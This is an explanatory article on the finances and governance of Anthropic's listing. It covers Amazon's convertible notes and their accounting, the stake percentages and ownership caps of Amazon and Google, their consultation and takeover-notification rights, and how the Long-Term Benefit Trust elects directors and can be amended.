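Amazon could have bought ordinary non-voting shares in 2023 instead of notes. At the same price, the dilution would have been similar, but Anthropic would not have reported the later charges, because companies do not normally record a loss when their own common stock rises in value.

When a note converts, Anthropic removes the liability from its balance sheet and records new stock. Conversion does not reverse earlier losses, but it prevents further losses on that note. The notes Amazon has kept can still produce losses, because they convert into about 1.56 billion shares and each $1 rise in the share price adds about $1.56 billion to their value. The price rose from $83 at the offering to $110.76 on 1 December, which would add about $43 billion. If Anthropic keeps the same accounting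 method and the price holds, it could report a very large loss for the last quarter of 2026 even if its business is profitable.

### How the same notes appear in Amazon's accounts

Amazon benefits from the same rise in value, but the gains reach its profits at different times. In its annual reports, it has classified the notes as available-for-sale debt securities, so an increase in their value appears on the balance sheet but stays out of profit until Amazon converts or sells them. Amazon raises the recorded value of its preferred stock when other investors pay a higher price for similar shares, and this increase goes directly into profit.

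A funding round can therefore raise Amazon's profit by billions without Amazon selling any of its stake. In September 2025 Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, almost three times its previous one. Amazon then reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion for the quarter, according to *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, a Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit. Alphabet reported $10.7 billion of net gains on its shareholdings for the same quarter without naming the companies, but people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic accounted for part of the gain.

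Amazon's $16.8 billion gain in the first quarter of 2026 included $12.3 billion from an upward revaluation. Amazon told Fortune that the revaluation resulted from the Series G round and the conversion of notes into preferred stock. The other $4.5 billion had probably built up on the notes earlier and entered profit only when Amazon converted them.

Cape Fear sums up the two companies' accounts as "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge." This is broadly right for the notes, although the gain and the charge can appear in different quarters. It fits the $12.3 billion gain less well, because Amazon attributed that gain mainly to its preferred stock. A company does not usually revalue its own preferred stock every quarter, so Anthropic probably had no matching charge for most of it.

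The two companies may also disagree about what a note is worth. The notes have no market price, so Amazon estimates their value, adjusting for each security's rights and the expected timing of events such as a listing, as INDmoney explains.

Amazon's gains, like Anthropic's losses, are not cash. Protos valued Amazon's whole interest in Anthropic at $386 billion on 1 December 2026, counting every note as converted. On the same day Amazon announced that it would borrow $13 billion by selling its own convertible notes. It had spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in over the year to September, mostly because it was investing in AI infrastructure. It could not use the Anthropic shares to cover the gap. The agreement with the underwriters releases only 1.8% of them after 27 days and keeps some locked up for as long as a year. Amazon may not lend the shares in the meantime, and a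 bank that accepted them as collateral would have to agree to the same restrictions.

### From 14.7% to 23.8%

Full conversion would give Amazon about 1.56 billion new shares and raise its stake from 14.7% to 23.8%. Anthropic issues those shares only when Amazon converts.

The two percentages follow from the share counts in three steps:

- Amazon's 1.92 billion shares ÷ 0.147 gives about 13.06 billion shares in total after the offering. Google's figures, 1.79 billion and 13.7%, give almost the same total.
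- Full conversion would raise Amazon's holding to 3.48 billion shares and the total to about 14.62 billion.
- 3.48 billion ÷ 14.62 billion is 23.8%.

Other stockholders would keep the same number of shares but own a smaller percentage. Google's stake would fall from 13.7% to about 12.2%, and everyone else's combined stake from 71.6% to about 64%. Anthropic later enlarged the offering by 302 million shares, so full conversion would now give Amazon about 23.3%.

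Press reports have also put Amazon's stake at close to 20%. INDmoney arrives at 19.7% by adding the $92.5 billion of preferred stock to the $97.9 billion of notes and dividing by Anthropic's $965 billion valuation. It describes this figure as an estimate of Amazon's economic interest, not a confirmed percentage of the shares.

That estimate and the 23.8% describe roughly the same holding, including the unconverted notes, but as a percentage of different totals. A valuation such as $965 billion normally covers the fully diluted share count. Clubic reports a diluted value of about $1,405 billion at $78 a share, which implies 18.0 billion shares. Amazon's 3.48 billion would be 19.3% of that.

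| Figure for Amazon | What it measures | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | The cap on its ownership | Published accounts do not specify |
| 14.7% | 1.92bn shares after the offering | 13.06bn outstanding shares |
| 19.7% | $190.4bn of preferred stock and notes in June 2026 | Anthropic's $965bn valuation |
| 23.8% | 3.48bn shares, with every note converted | 14.62bn outstanding shares, including the new ones |

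### Amazon's 12% cap

The 12% in the table is a cap on Amazon's holding, not an estimate of it. The cap predates the listing, since Amazon had already disclosed in its June accounts that one applied to the notes. No reason for the cap appears in published accounts.

The 12% cap may cover only some of Amazon's shares, such as those that come from notes, which would explain how Amazon can own 14.7%. Clubic, citing Bloomberg, describes the cap as a limit on conversions, which would fit this reading.

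The cap could also be based on a larger total. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 12% of 16.0 billion, and a plausible count gives almost exactly that total. It starts with the fully diluted total of about 18.0 billion shares and leaves out two groups. One is the roughly 1.15 billion new shares that Anthropic planned, as of mid-November, to issue in the public offering and the private placement. The other is 847 million shares that, according to Mint, belong to a public benefit subsidiary Anthropic owns. The match may be a coincidence, but it would explain why Amazon stopped converting at 1.92 billion shares.

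Asianet Newsable quotes the prospectus as saying that Amazon "elected not to waive" the cap, which implies that Amazon had some power to waive it. The wording does not establish whether Amazon could do so alone or would also need Anthropic's agreement. If Amazon can act alone, Anthropic cannot rely on the cap to keep Amazon's holding small.

It is also unclear how long Amazon's decision lasts. The phrase "has elected not to waive" might refer only to the listing, in which case Amazon could change its mind later. Clubic reports that Amazon has promised to keep the cap, which would be a stronger commitment. Neither account gives a notice period. Investors in listed companies often have to give 61 days' notice before raising a cap of this kind, but Amazon's contract may have a different period or none.

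### What the cap leaves Amazon free to do

The cap limits the number of shares Amazon holds but hardly affects how much it gains when Anthropic's share price rises. For each $1 increase, Amazon's shares gain $1.92 billion and its notes gain about $1.56 billion. Asianet Newsable's estimate that each $1 increase is worth about $1.9 billion to Amazon includes only the shares, which leaves out about 45% of the gain.

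At the offering price of $83, Amazon's shares were worth about $159 billion and its remaining notes about $130 billion, for a total of $289 billion. NDTV Profit's *$308 Billion* gives the same $159 billion for the shares and $272 billion for full conversion. The $272 billion assumes a price of $78, so it is not comparable with the figures based on $83.

If Anthropic's value collapsed, Amazon would be better off with notes than with shares, because it would still be a lender. But until it converts the notes, Amazon receives no dividends on the 1.56 billion shares it could obtain, unless the notes' terms provide otherwise. It also cannot sell those shares on the stock market or use them in the few votes that Delaware law gives to Class N.

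Amazon could probably still convert all of its notes over time without waiving the cap, but it would have to sell shares to make room. If it sold 500 million Class N shares to outside investors after the lock-up ends, its holding would fall to 1.42 billion, and it could then convert enough notes to return to 1.92 billion. It would have no notes left after about three rounds. This would fail only if the cap also counted shares Amazon had already sold, which would be unusual for a limit on ownership.

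The credit facility might bring Amazon up against its cap sooner. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more and would now receive common stock for it. At $83 a share, the full amount would convert to about 181 million new shares. If Amazon is already at its limit, it would have to sell other shares or waive the cap to take them, unless the contract has an exception or Anthropic has issued enough new stock to others in the meantime. Published accounts of the facility do not cover this.

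### Google's cap

Google's 15% cap became public by accident in 2025. Siegler recounts in *The Curious Case of Amazon's Anthropic Stake* that Anthropic's lawyers sent the New York Times court documents without the redactions that hide such details in the public copies. Siegler used Google's stake, then 14%, to work out Amazon's, which neither company had published, and concluded that it was probably much larger.

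Accounts of the 2026 prospectus give Google's limit as 14.99%. This is probably the same cap stated more precisely, because 14.99% is the highest percentage below 15% at two decimal places. Published accounts do not mention a reason for the cap or a right for Google to waive it.

Infobae reports that Google, with 13.7% of the stock after the offering, has not reached its limit. This comparison assumes that Google's cap is measured against outstanding shares, though Amazon's evidently is not. On a fully diluted basis, Google's 1.79 billion shares are only about 9.9% of Anthropic, so a cap measured that way would leave Google much more room.

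Google's next investments could bring its stake close to the cap. The Legal 500 describes Google's $30 billion commitment as an agreement to buy notes, and Google may have $20 billion of it left after its share purchase in November. If Google invested all of that and later converted the notes at $83 a share, it would get about 241 million more shares. Its stake would rise from about 13.4% of the outstanding stock, after the enlarged offering, to about 14.9%, just below the cap. At the December price of $110.76, its stake would reach about 14.6%. The actual stake depends on the conversion prices of the new notes, and Anthropic redacted several of those prices from the contracts it filed.

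## No board seat, no observer, but a right to be consulted

A contract can give even a non-voting shareholder access to a company's decisions. A board seat is usually the most valuable form of access. Amazon and Google apparently have neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, but by 2024 both had a contractual right to consult and advise the company's managers. Amazon also had a right to early notice of a possible takeover.

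### What directors and observers can do

Directors decide by majority vote. They choose the chief executive, approve budgets and share sales, and must approve a merger before stockholders can vote on it. They usually receive papers several days before a meeting and can ask for almost any company record relevant to their work. An investor's nominee has only one vote, which on a board of seven decides the result only if the other six directors split evenly. But the nominee learns of a plan while it can still be changed and can argue against it at the meeting.

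In return, a director owes the company fiduciary duties, legal duties to act carefully and to put the company's interests ahead of anyone else's, including those of the director's employer. An Amazon executive on Anthropic's board could not lawfully vote to buy more Trainium chips just because it would help Amazon. The other directors would probably ask the executive to leave the room for that discussion.

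Board observers may usually speak at meetings but generally owe no fiduciary duties, so the company uses a contract to bind them to confidentiality and reserve the right to exclude them when the board discusses a conflict of interest or takes legal advice. In 2019 a US federal appeals court relied on these differences between observers and directors when it ruled that two non-voting observers at Tibet Pharmaceuticals did not share the directors' liability for misleading statements in a share offering.

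If Anthropic's board considered selling new stock that would rank ahead of Class N, Class N holders would probably have no vote on the sale. An Amazon director would read the proposal before the meeting and could vote against it. An observer would also read it beforehand and could warn the directors that Amazon would invest less in future. With neither a director nor an observer, Amazon might learn of the sale only when Anthropic announced it. It could then ask to inspect the board minutes as a stockholder, but the directors would already have decided.

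Amazon and Google probably lose less from having no board seat or observer than a purely financial investor would. They sell Anthropic computing power, so they already know a good deal about how much it buys from them. Even with a seat, they would have to stay out of many of the discussions that interested them most, such as those on model research or other companies' chips, because they are also competitors.

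### The evidence for each company

For Google, the most direct evidence is still the court filings of March 2025, which ruled out both a board seat and an observer. The Competition and Markets Authority had already found in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google's investments gave it no right to board representation, though the decision does not mention observers. Anthropic also told the agency that, to its knowledge, no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust worked or had ever worked at Google.

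This evidence predates most of Google's investment, so Google could have negotiated a board observer since then. A board seat is much less likely, because a prospectus has to name every director and reporters would have noticed a Google executive on the list. Published accounts of the prospectus mention neither a seat nor an observer for Google.

The evidence on Amazon is more recent but less direct. Mint's *Explained*, an article on Anthropic's cloud commitments, reports that Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer position, in a passage based on the registration statement. NDTV Profit reports the same in almost identical words, so the two articles probably amount to one source. Both paraphrase the filing instead of quoting it, and both seem to count one of Amazon's funding promises twice. Their details call for some caution, but they are unlikely to have misreported something as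 simple as whether Amazon has a seat or an observer.

### The rights in the side letters

Google's consultation rights come from a side letter with Anthropic. The two companies signed the first version in October 2022, around the time Google first invested, and the most recent known version in August 2024.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) learned of the letter on 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon. Amazon disclosed its own rights the same day. *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA's decision, describes those rights but redacts the phrase that would identify the document containing them. That document is very likely a side letter too, since the rights are so similar to those in the first letter.

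The table shows which of these rights the CMA published and which it redacted at the companies' request.

| Right in 2024 | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Consult with and advise management on significant business issues | Yes; examples of the issues redacted | Yes; examples of the issues redacted |
| Address Anthropic on its concerns | Yes, for concerns about significant business issues; rest of the clause redacted | Yes, according to the decision's summary; no details |
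| Early notice of a change of control | Yes, according to a separate summary; apparently redacted in the full decision | Unknown |
| Other terms | A further promise by Anthropic, entirely redacted | Two further rights, entirely redacted |

One of Google's two redacted rights may be the right to address Anthropic, which appears in the summary of the decision but not in the list of rights in its main text. The subject of the other right would still be unknown. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also redacted a separate agreement between Google and Anthropic in the passages about Google's shares. Google told the CMA about it in October 2024. The side letter dates from August 2024, two months after the CMA sent Google its first questions. Google and Anthropic may have changed some terms because of the inquiry, but the public text does not show whether they did.

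The unredacted wording closely resembles that of a "management rights letter". American venture capital funds routinely ask for these letters, partly because the rights help them avoid strict federal rules on investing pension money. Under the model letter of the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, an investor without a board seat may consult with and advise management on significant business issues and address the board about its concerns.

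The resemblance suggests what some of the redactions may contain. The model letter gives management's annual operating plan as its example of a significant business issue, and management promises to meet the investor regularly during the year. Amazon's redactions come at the same two points, after the word "including" and in the sentence about what else Anthropic had agreed to do. The model letter also entitles an investor without a seat to copies of the board's papers. If Amazon or Google kept that term, it could have read much of what an observer reads without attending meetings. The public text does not confirm these inferences.

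The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar consultation rights, and the standard form also helps explain this. Those investors' interests may differ from Google's, so Anthropic could receive conflicting advice and have to choose which to follow. This was one reason the CMA thought consultation rights alone were unlikely to give Google material influence.

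### What consultation adds without a vote

A right to consult obliges managers to listen but leaves the decision with them. Anthropic would have to hear Google's advice against entering a new business, for example, but could enter it the next day. If Anthropic refused to meet Google, Google could sue for breach of contract, but it would struggle to prove that the missed meeting had cost it money.

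| | Board seat | Board observer | Consultation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Board papers and almost any relevant company record | Most board papers, except those the company withholds | Whatever management shares, plus any documents the contract promises |
| Timing | Before the decision | Before the decision | Before or after it, depending on when the parties meet and what the contract requires |
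| Vote | One vote on every board decision, unless a conflict prevents it | None | None |
| Fiduciary duty | Owed to the company | Generally none; the contract sets the limits | None; the contract sets the limits |
| Usual audience | The full board | The full board | Management, and possibly the board |

Having no fiduciary duty to Anthropic gives Google an advantage. A director would have to give advice in Anthropic's interest, whereas a Google executive exercising a consultation right may openly argue for Google's. Anthropic's managers know this and can discount the advice, but they may still take it seriously because Google also supplies chips and may provide future funding.

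Evidence of how the parties used these rights covers only Google and ends in late 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed internal documents from Google and Anthropic and found a lot of contact between them, most of it technical and about the agreements under which Google supplied computing power and resold Claude. It found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google's interests when setting its commercial policy. Anthropic told the CMA that it did not base its strategy on how its decisions might affect its investors' other businesses.

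Internal documents are reasonably good evidence of whether managers changed plans to please Google, since a manager who did so would probably have told someone the reason in writing. They are weaker evidence about informal pressure, because managers who know that a large investor dislikes an idea may never propose it, leaving no change to record. There is no comparable finding for Amazon, because the Competition and Markets Authority closed that case without deciding whether Amazon had influence. It did say that consultation and advice rights could contribute to material influence in some circumstances.

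### Amazon's right to hear of a takeover first

Amazon's most unusual known right is a "right of first notification" of a possible change of control, which gives it time to make a counteroffer. A change of control usually means a merger, the sale of most of a company's business, or the purchase of more than half its votes. The right is public only because the Competition and Markets Authority described it in the separate summary of *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*. In the full decision, published on 17 October 2024, a redaction mark replaces the part of the same sentence that describes the right.

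In the full decision, the list of Amazon's rights ends with an entirely blank item, but the footnote still refers to sections 3(a) to 3(e) of Amazon's document. If this item is the notification right, as seems likely, the right has five parts. They may well cover matters such as the contents of the notice and the time allowed for a reply. The length of that period is not public.

A right of first notification is weaker than a right of first refusal, which would let Amazon buy Anthropic by matching another bidder's terms. Amazon gets only information and time. If another technology company made an offer for Anthropic, the process would probably go as follows:

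1. The bidder makes a private offer to Anthropic's directors.
2. Anthropic notifies Amazon. It may or may not have to disclose the bidder's name and price.
3. Amazon has a fixed period in which to make a counteroffer. Anthropic would probably breach the contract if it accepted the first offer before the period ended.
4. The directors compare the offers. They have no evident duty to prefer Amazon's, and as directors of a public benefit corporation they have to consider more than the price.
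5. The stockholders with votes approve or reject the chosen deal. Amazon's Class N shares normally have no vote on it.

The waiting period makes it harder for a bidder to rush Anthropic. Bidders sometimes make offers that expire within a day or two, so that the target has no time to look for a better one. If Amazon had ten days to respond, a two-day offer would expire before Anthropic could safely accept it.

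The right could also discourage other companies from bidding. Suppose Anthropic is equally likely to be worth $80 billion or $120 billion to any buyer, and that Amazon knows which but a rival bidder does not. The rival offers the average, $100 billion. If Anthropic is worth $80 billion, Amazon stays out and the rival overpays by $20 billion. If it is worth $120 billion, Amazon makes a counteroffer and the two companies push the price up towards $120 billion, leaving the winner almost no profit. The rival could avoid the loss by offering only $80 billion, but it would then roughly break even at best after paying lawyers and bankers, so it might reasonably decide not to bid.

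This example exaggerates the problem, because Amazon does not know Anthropic's exact value. It knows how much computing power it supplies and how well Claude sells on its cloud service, and it may have learned more through consultation. A bidder might also have plans that make Anthropic worth more to it than to Amazon. The bidder could ask Anthropic for a break fee, a payment owed if Anthropic signs a deal and then accepts a better offer. On a $100 billion deal, a 3% fee would be $3 billion, which would easily cover the cost of preparing the bid.

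Amazon could gain from making a counteroffer even if another bidder won. With all its notes converted, Amazon would own 23.8% of Anthropic on the projected share count. If the counteroffer made the other bidder raise its price by $10 billion, Amazon would receive about $2.4 billion of the increase. But the other bidder might withdraw and leave Amazon to buy a company it did not want.

Buying Anthropic would take Amazon far above its 12% ownership cap, but directors who had agreed to sell it the whole company could presumably waive the cap too. Price is a much greater obstacle. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at its listing, and Amazon was spending more cash than its business generated, so it would probably have to pay mostly in its own shares. The right is therefore more useful to Amazon today as a warning. If a rival cloud company tried to buy Anthropic, Amazon would have some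 time to protect its supply and resale contracts before a deal was final.

### Whether the rights survived the listing

Published accounts of Anthropic's prospectus do not show whether any of these rights still exist. The shares themselves do not carry them. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the rights of Class A and Class N holders as identical except for voting and conversion. A right to consult management or to hear of a takeover first would therefore have to come from a separate contract, and a buyer of Amazon's shares would not automatically receive it.

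Rijo's list of the exhibits to the October filing includes a stockholders' agreement and the investors' rights and financing agreements, but no side letter. SEC rules generally require a company to file its contracts with shareholders named in the prospectus unless the contracts are immaterial. If the list is complete, the likely explanations are that the side letters ended, that Anthropic moved their terms into the agreements it filed, or that it judged what remained of them immaterial.

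The consultation rights most likely ended. The venture capital association's model letter expires when the company completes a public offering, and investors' rights to private financial information usually end then too. But Amazon and Google negotiated their own terms, and Google revised its letter at least once, so either could have asked for a longer period.

Consultation would also be less convenient for both sides now that Anthropic is listed. Regulation FD, an American rule, generally prevents a listed company from giving important unpublished information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it, unless they agree to keep it confidential. Amazon could agree to this, but insider trading law would then restrict its sales of Anthropic shares until the information became public or out of date. That could be a problem for Amazon, which may need to sell shares to make room under its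 cap before it converts more notes.

Since the listing, Amazon has received quarterly accounts and prompt reports of major events, like every other stockholder. These reports usually arrive after the board has acted, so they do not replace a director's chance to object beforehand.

The right of first notification is harder to judge, because it is not part of the standard letter and has no usual expiry date. It could still work with Anthropic listed, because a bidder could not gain control just by buying shares on Nasdaq. All the Class A shares together have less than half of the general vote, and the Trust elects most of the directors. The bidder would have to negotiate with Anthropic, which could then notify Amazon. But a promise to warn one shareholder about takeover bids would matter to other investors, because it might discourage bidders and reduce the price those investors could get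 for their shares. Anthropic would probably have had to disclose the promise in the prospectus if it were still in force. Published accounts do not mention it, which is modest evidence that the right has ended.

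## The Long-Term Benefit Trust and why non-voting shares matter to it

Since November 2024 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the right to elect most of Anthropic's directors. Until the listing two years later, a large enough majority of voting stockholders could change or abolish that right. Amazon and Google had no board seats, but if their shares had counted towards that majority, they could have helped decide who controlled the board.

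### The Trust's purpose

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it argued that stockholders' powers to elect, remove and sue directors push boards to favour stockholders over everyone else the company affects. Anthropic expected AI to have unusually large externalities, which are effects on people outside a transaction. One example is the risk that someone will misuse Claude, which affects members of the public who have no part in negotiating its sale.

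The public also cannot enforce the directors' balancing duty. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that being a public benefit corporation gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The Trust gives people with no financial stake the power to appoint and dismiss directors. Anthropic hoped this would lead the board to reward managers for testing new models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a competitor reached the market first.

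The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a "purpose trust", a form that Delaware law allows. Most trusts manage property for particular people, but this one serves the same stated purpose as the company. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the project, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must make sure the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The trustees therefore cannot ignore stockholders' returns.

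### How trustees get the job

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews:

- Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who became chair
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher
- Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US

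Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about appointments, but they make the final choice. Stockholders have no role in choosing trustees, so Amazon and Google could not have put anyone on the Trust even if their shares had carried votes.

The trustees receive no shares. They earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). A trustee might well want to keep that income, but the other trustees, not Anthropic's managers, decide on re-election.

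The Trust has often had fewer than five members. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and the Trust had replaced neither by mid-2024. It was down to three members again in August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge of the California Supreme Court, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Trustees who might want a job at Anthropic later have a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, though Cuéllar's move is not evidence that he was lenient as a trustee.

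### Class T and the move from one director to a majority

The Trust's power comes from Class T, a small block of stock that only the Trust holds. The shares have almost no investment value, but they carry the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic created the class in May 2023 by amending its charter at the close of its Series C funding round. Its first investment documents, from 2021, had included an earlier version of the Trust called the Long-Term Benefit Committee.

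The same amendment created a board seat that Series C and later investors would elect. Amazon and Google could not vote in that election because their shares were non-voting.

The Trust's seats on the five-member board increased from one to two to three. Each step had a latest date but could come earlier if Anthropic raised enough money. The charter (formally the certificate of incorporation) set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. TIME reported that this step would come in November 2024. Eight months earlier, in March 2024, Amazon paid the remaining $2.75 billion of its first investment. That payment therefore probably took Anthropic past $6 billion, which gave the Trust its majority two and a half years early.

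| Date | Directors the Trust could elect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One of five | Planned date of the first election, but the Trust elected nobody |
| May 2024 | One of five | Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined the board |
| July 2024 | Two of five | No appointment announced |
| November 2024 | Three of five | No appointment announced |
| May 2025 | A majority | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joined the board |
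| April 2026 | A majority | Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board |
| May 2026 | A majority | Kreps left the board |

When Narasimhan joined, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. The board then had seven members, so the Trust must have had four appointees. Three were Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. The fourth was either Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February, or Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Amodei is more likely, because she seems to have kept her seat when the right to fill it passed to the Trust in 2024. If so, the Trust's majority included a founder and senior manager of the company.

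That majority lasted about five weeks, until Kreps's departure left the Trust with three appointees on a board of six. A March 2025 version of the certificate gives the chief executive a second vote to break ties, unless he has a conflict of interest. If that rule still applied, Dario Amodei would have had the deciding vote in a tie.

Even with a majority of the board, the Trust's appointees could not make every decision alone. The 2025 certificate lets a separate agreement with investors reserve certain decisions, which then need the support of either the director elected by preferred stockholders or at least 61% of the board. Three directors out of five are 60%, and four out of seven are 57%, so both majorities fall short. The certificate does not list the reserved decisions, so it is unclear whether they include replacing the chief executive.

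### The votes needed to change the Trust

Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. Trustees and stockholders could agree on changes, and so could trustees and directors until the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Stockholders could also make changes without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority of them agreed. Anthropic called this last option a "failsafe" and said the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

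Anthropic did not publish the percentages. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the 2023 certificate from the State of Delaware in 2024 and quoted the rule in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Stockholders could reach the threshold in two ways, and both became harder one year after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board.

| Way to reach the threshold | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
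|---|---|---|
| Approval by three separate groups | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock and of the votes of other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the votes of other voting preferred stock |
| One count of all eligible votes | 75% | 85% |

Eligible shares are those "entitled to vote generally". The certificate expressly excludes non-voting preferred stock, the kind Amazon held before the listing. In the single count it also excludes the votes of Class T, so the Trust could not vote on its own survival. Convertible notes did not count either, because they were not yet shares.

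Amending the Trust's powers in the certificate also required the support of at least 75% of the directors, which meant four out of five or six out of seven. Once the Trust had filled three of five seats, at least two of its appointees would have had to agree to any reduction in its powers. Stein-Perlman thought this would protect the Trust a great deal, though only against changes to the certificate.

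### One vote, with and without Amazon and Google

Suppose Anthropic has 1,000 shares. Amazon and Google together own 250, and other stockholders own the remaining 750. Someone proposes to take away the Trust's right to elect directors, and the vote goes by the single count. The table shows how many of the other 750 shares would have to support the proposal for it to pass.

| Treatment of Amazon's and Google's 250 shares | Needed at 75% | Needed at 85% |
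|---|---|---|
| They do not count, as the certificate provides | 563 shares (75%) | 638 shares (85%) |
| They count, and both companies vote for the change | 500 shares (67%) | 600 shares (80%) |
| They count, and both companies vote against it | All 750 shares | The change cannot pass |

Even with voting shares, Amazon and Google could not have overruled the Trust on their own in any of these cases. But their votes would have made it easier for other stockholders to do so, especially before November 2025, when those votes would have reduced the support required from the others from three quarters to two thirds. The two companies would also have gained a veto under the 85% rule, which they could have used to protect the Trust or to demand something in return for allowing a change.

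Leaving their shares out also increases everyone else's influence. In the example, holders of 638 shares could rewrite the Trust's powers, although they own less than two thirds of the company.

The founders probably benefited most from this. Weinberg and Pau report that Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic in August 2026, and that he had described the seven founders' stakes as roughly equal. Together they would have had about 14%, or 140 of the 1,000 shares. That is too little to block an 85% vote if all shares count, but if only 750 count, it is almost 19% of the votes, which is enough. The alternative, approval by separate groups, also required 75% of the founders' voting stock. So if the rule was still in force that summer, outside investors probably could not have changed the Trust without the founders' help.

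### Stein-Perlman's criticism and Anthropic's reply

In May 2024, before he had seen the certificate, Stein-Perlman argued that the Trust might be powerless. Anthropic had presented the Trust as a safeguard against commercial pressure, while acknowledging that a supermajority of stockholders could overrule it. Without knowing the percentages required, outsiders could not judge how difficult that was. If a few large investors could do it, the trustees would have power only as long as they did nothing those investors disliked, and the threat of a vote might be enough to restrain them.

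He also suspected that Anthropic was keeping the details private because they would look bad, since it could easily have published a percentage. This was the weaker part of his argument, because companies often keep agreements with investors confidential out of habit. He objected to Anthropic taking credit for the Trust without publishing the terms that would let others check it, but he did not claim that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

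TIME asked Israel the question about Amazon and Google a few days later. He replied that neither company owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors, and their shares would not count towards a supermajority to rewrite the Trust's rules. He said the same was true of holders of Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. A person familiar with the matter told TIME that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic.

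Israel was defending his employer, but the certificate supports his claim. It excludes non-voting preferred stock from both ways of reaching the threshold, so Amazon and Google could not vote to overrule the Trust. Stein-Perlman called the lack of serious problems in the document "a small positive update", and later tentatively judged the thresholds reasonable. He still wanted to know who held the voting shares and what the Trust's other documents contained.

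### What the reply left open

Other investors had votes, and most of them wanted a return on their money, as Amazon and Google did. Public information was not enough to work out how those votes were distributed. Only some Series C shares had votes, and the Series A investors had a separate say under one of the two methods.

Anthropic could also have changed the distribution of votes by issuing new voting shares. Suppose opponents of a change hold 20 of 100 votes, which is enough to block it at 85%. If Anthropic issues 34 more voting shares to investors who support the change, the opponents hold only 14.9% of the votes and can no longer block it. Before Anthropic sells or transfers stock with 50% or more of the total voting power, the certificate requires the company to give the Trust five days to intervene. The new shares would have only about 25%, so that requirement would not apply. Stein-Perlman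 would have preferred a trigger of 2%, though he admitted he did not know how much such a strict rule would burden the company. The directors would normally have to approve the new shares, which gave the Trust's appointees a chance to object.

The trustees' duties and procedures are in a separate Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published when Stein-Perlman wrote. Morley and colleagues report that the certificate, the Trust Agreement and the main contracts between the Trust and the company all use the same procedures for important amendments. This suggests that stockholders could not avoid the thresholds by changing a different document. But the report is a summary by lawyers who worked for Anthropic, and readers could not check it against the text.

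The Trust was also slow to use its rights. It elected its first director about eight months after the planned date, and Anthropic did not announce that Trust-elected directors held a majority until 17 months after the Trust gained the right to elect one. Recruiting directors for a company this important takes time, and the trustees may have been satisfied with the existing board. But the right to fill a seat does not change a board's decisions until a new director takes it. During those 17 months, Anthropic could truthfully say that the Trust had the power to elect most of the board, although others had chosen most of the directors.

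It is also uncertain whether the trustees would act against investors' wishes. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) considers the threat of removal a strength of the design. It calls the stockholders' power a "kill switch" and argues that companies need one, because mission guardians whom nobody can remove may harm both the investors and the mission. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel. Seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings in response. Unilever then overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights.

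In Gioino's *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (2026), Fried expects the kill switch to prevent a similar conflict at Anthropic, because trustees who want to keep their positions will give up plans that investors strongly oppose. Stein-Perlman had described the same behaviour as the Trust's main weakness. They disagree about whether it is more dangerous for trustees to damage a sound company for the sake of their principles or to give way when the company is taking a serious risk.

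Both arguments probably overstate how easily investors could have used the kill switch after November 2025. With an 85% threshold and a likely founder veto, trustees had little reason to fear removal while the founders supported them, but much more in a dispute with the founders. Even then, investors and founders together would have needed votes from some of the Trust's own board appointees, at least to amend the certificate. No such dispute has become public, so nobody knows how the trustees would behave in one.

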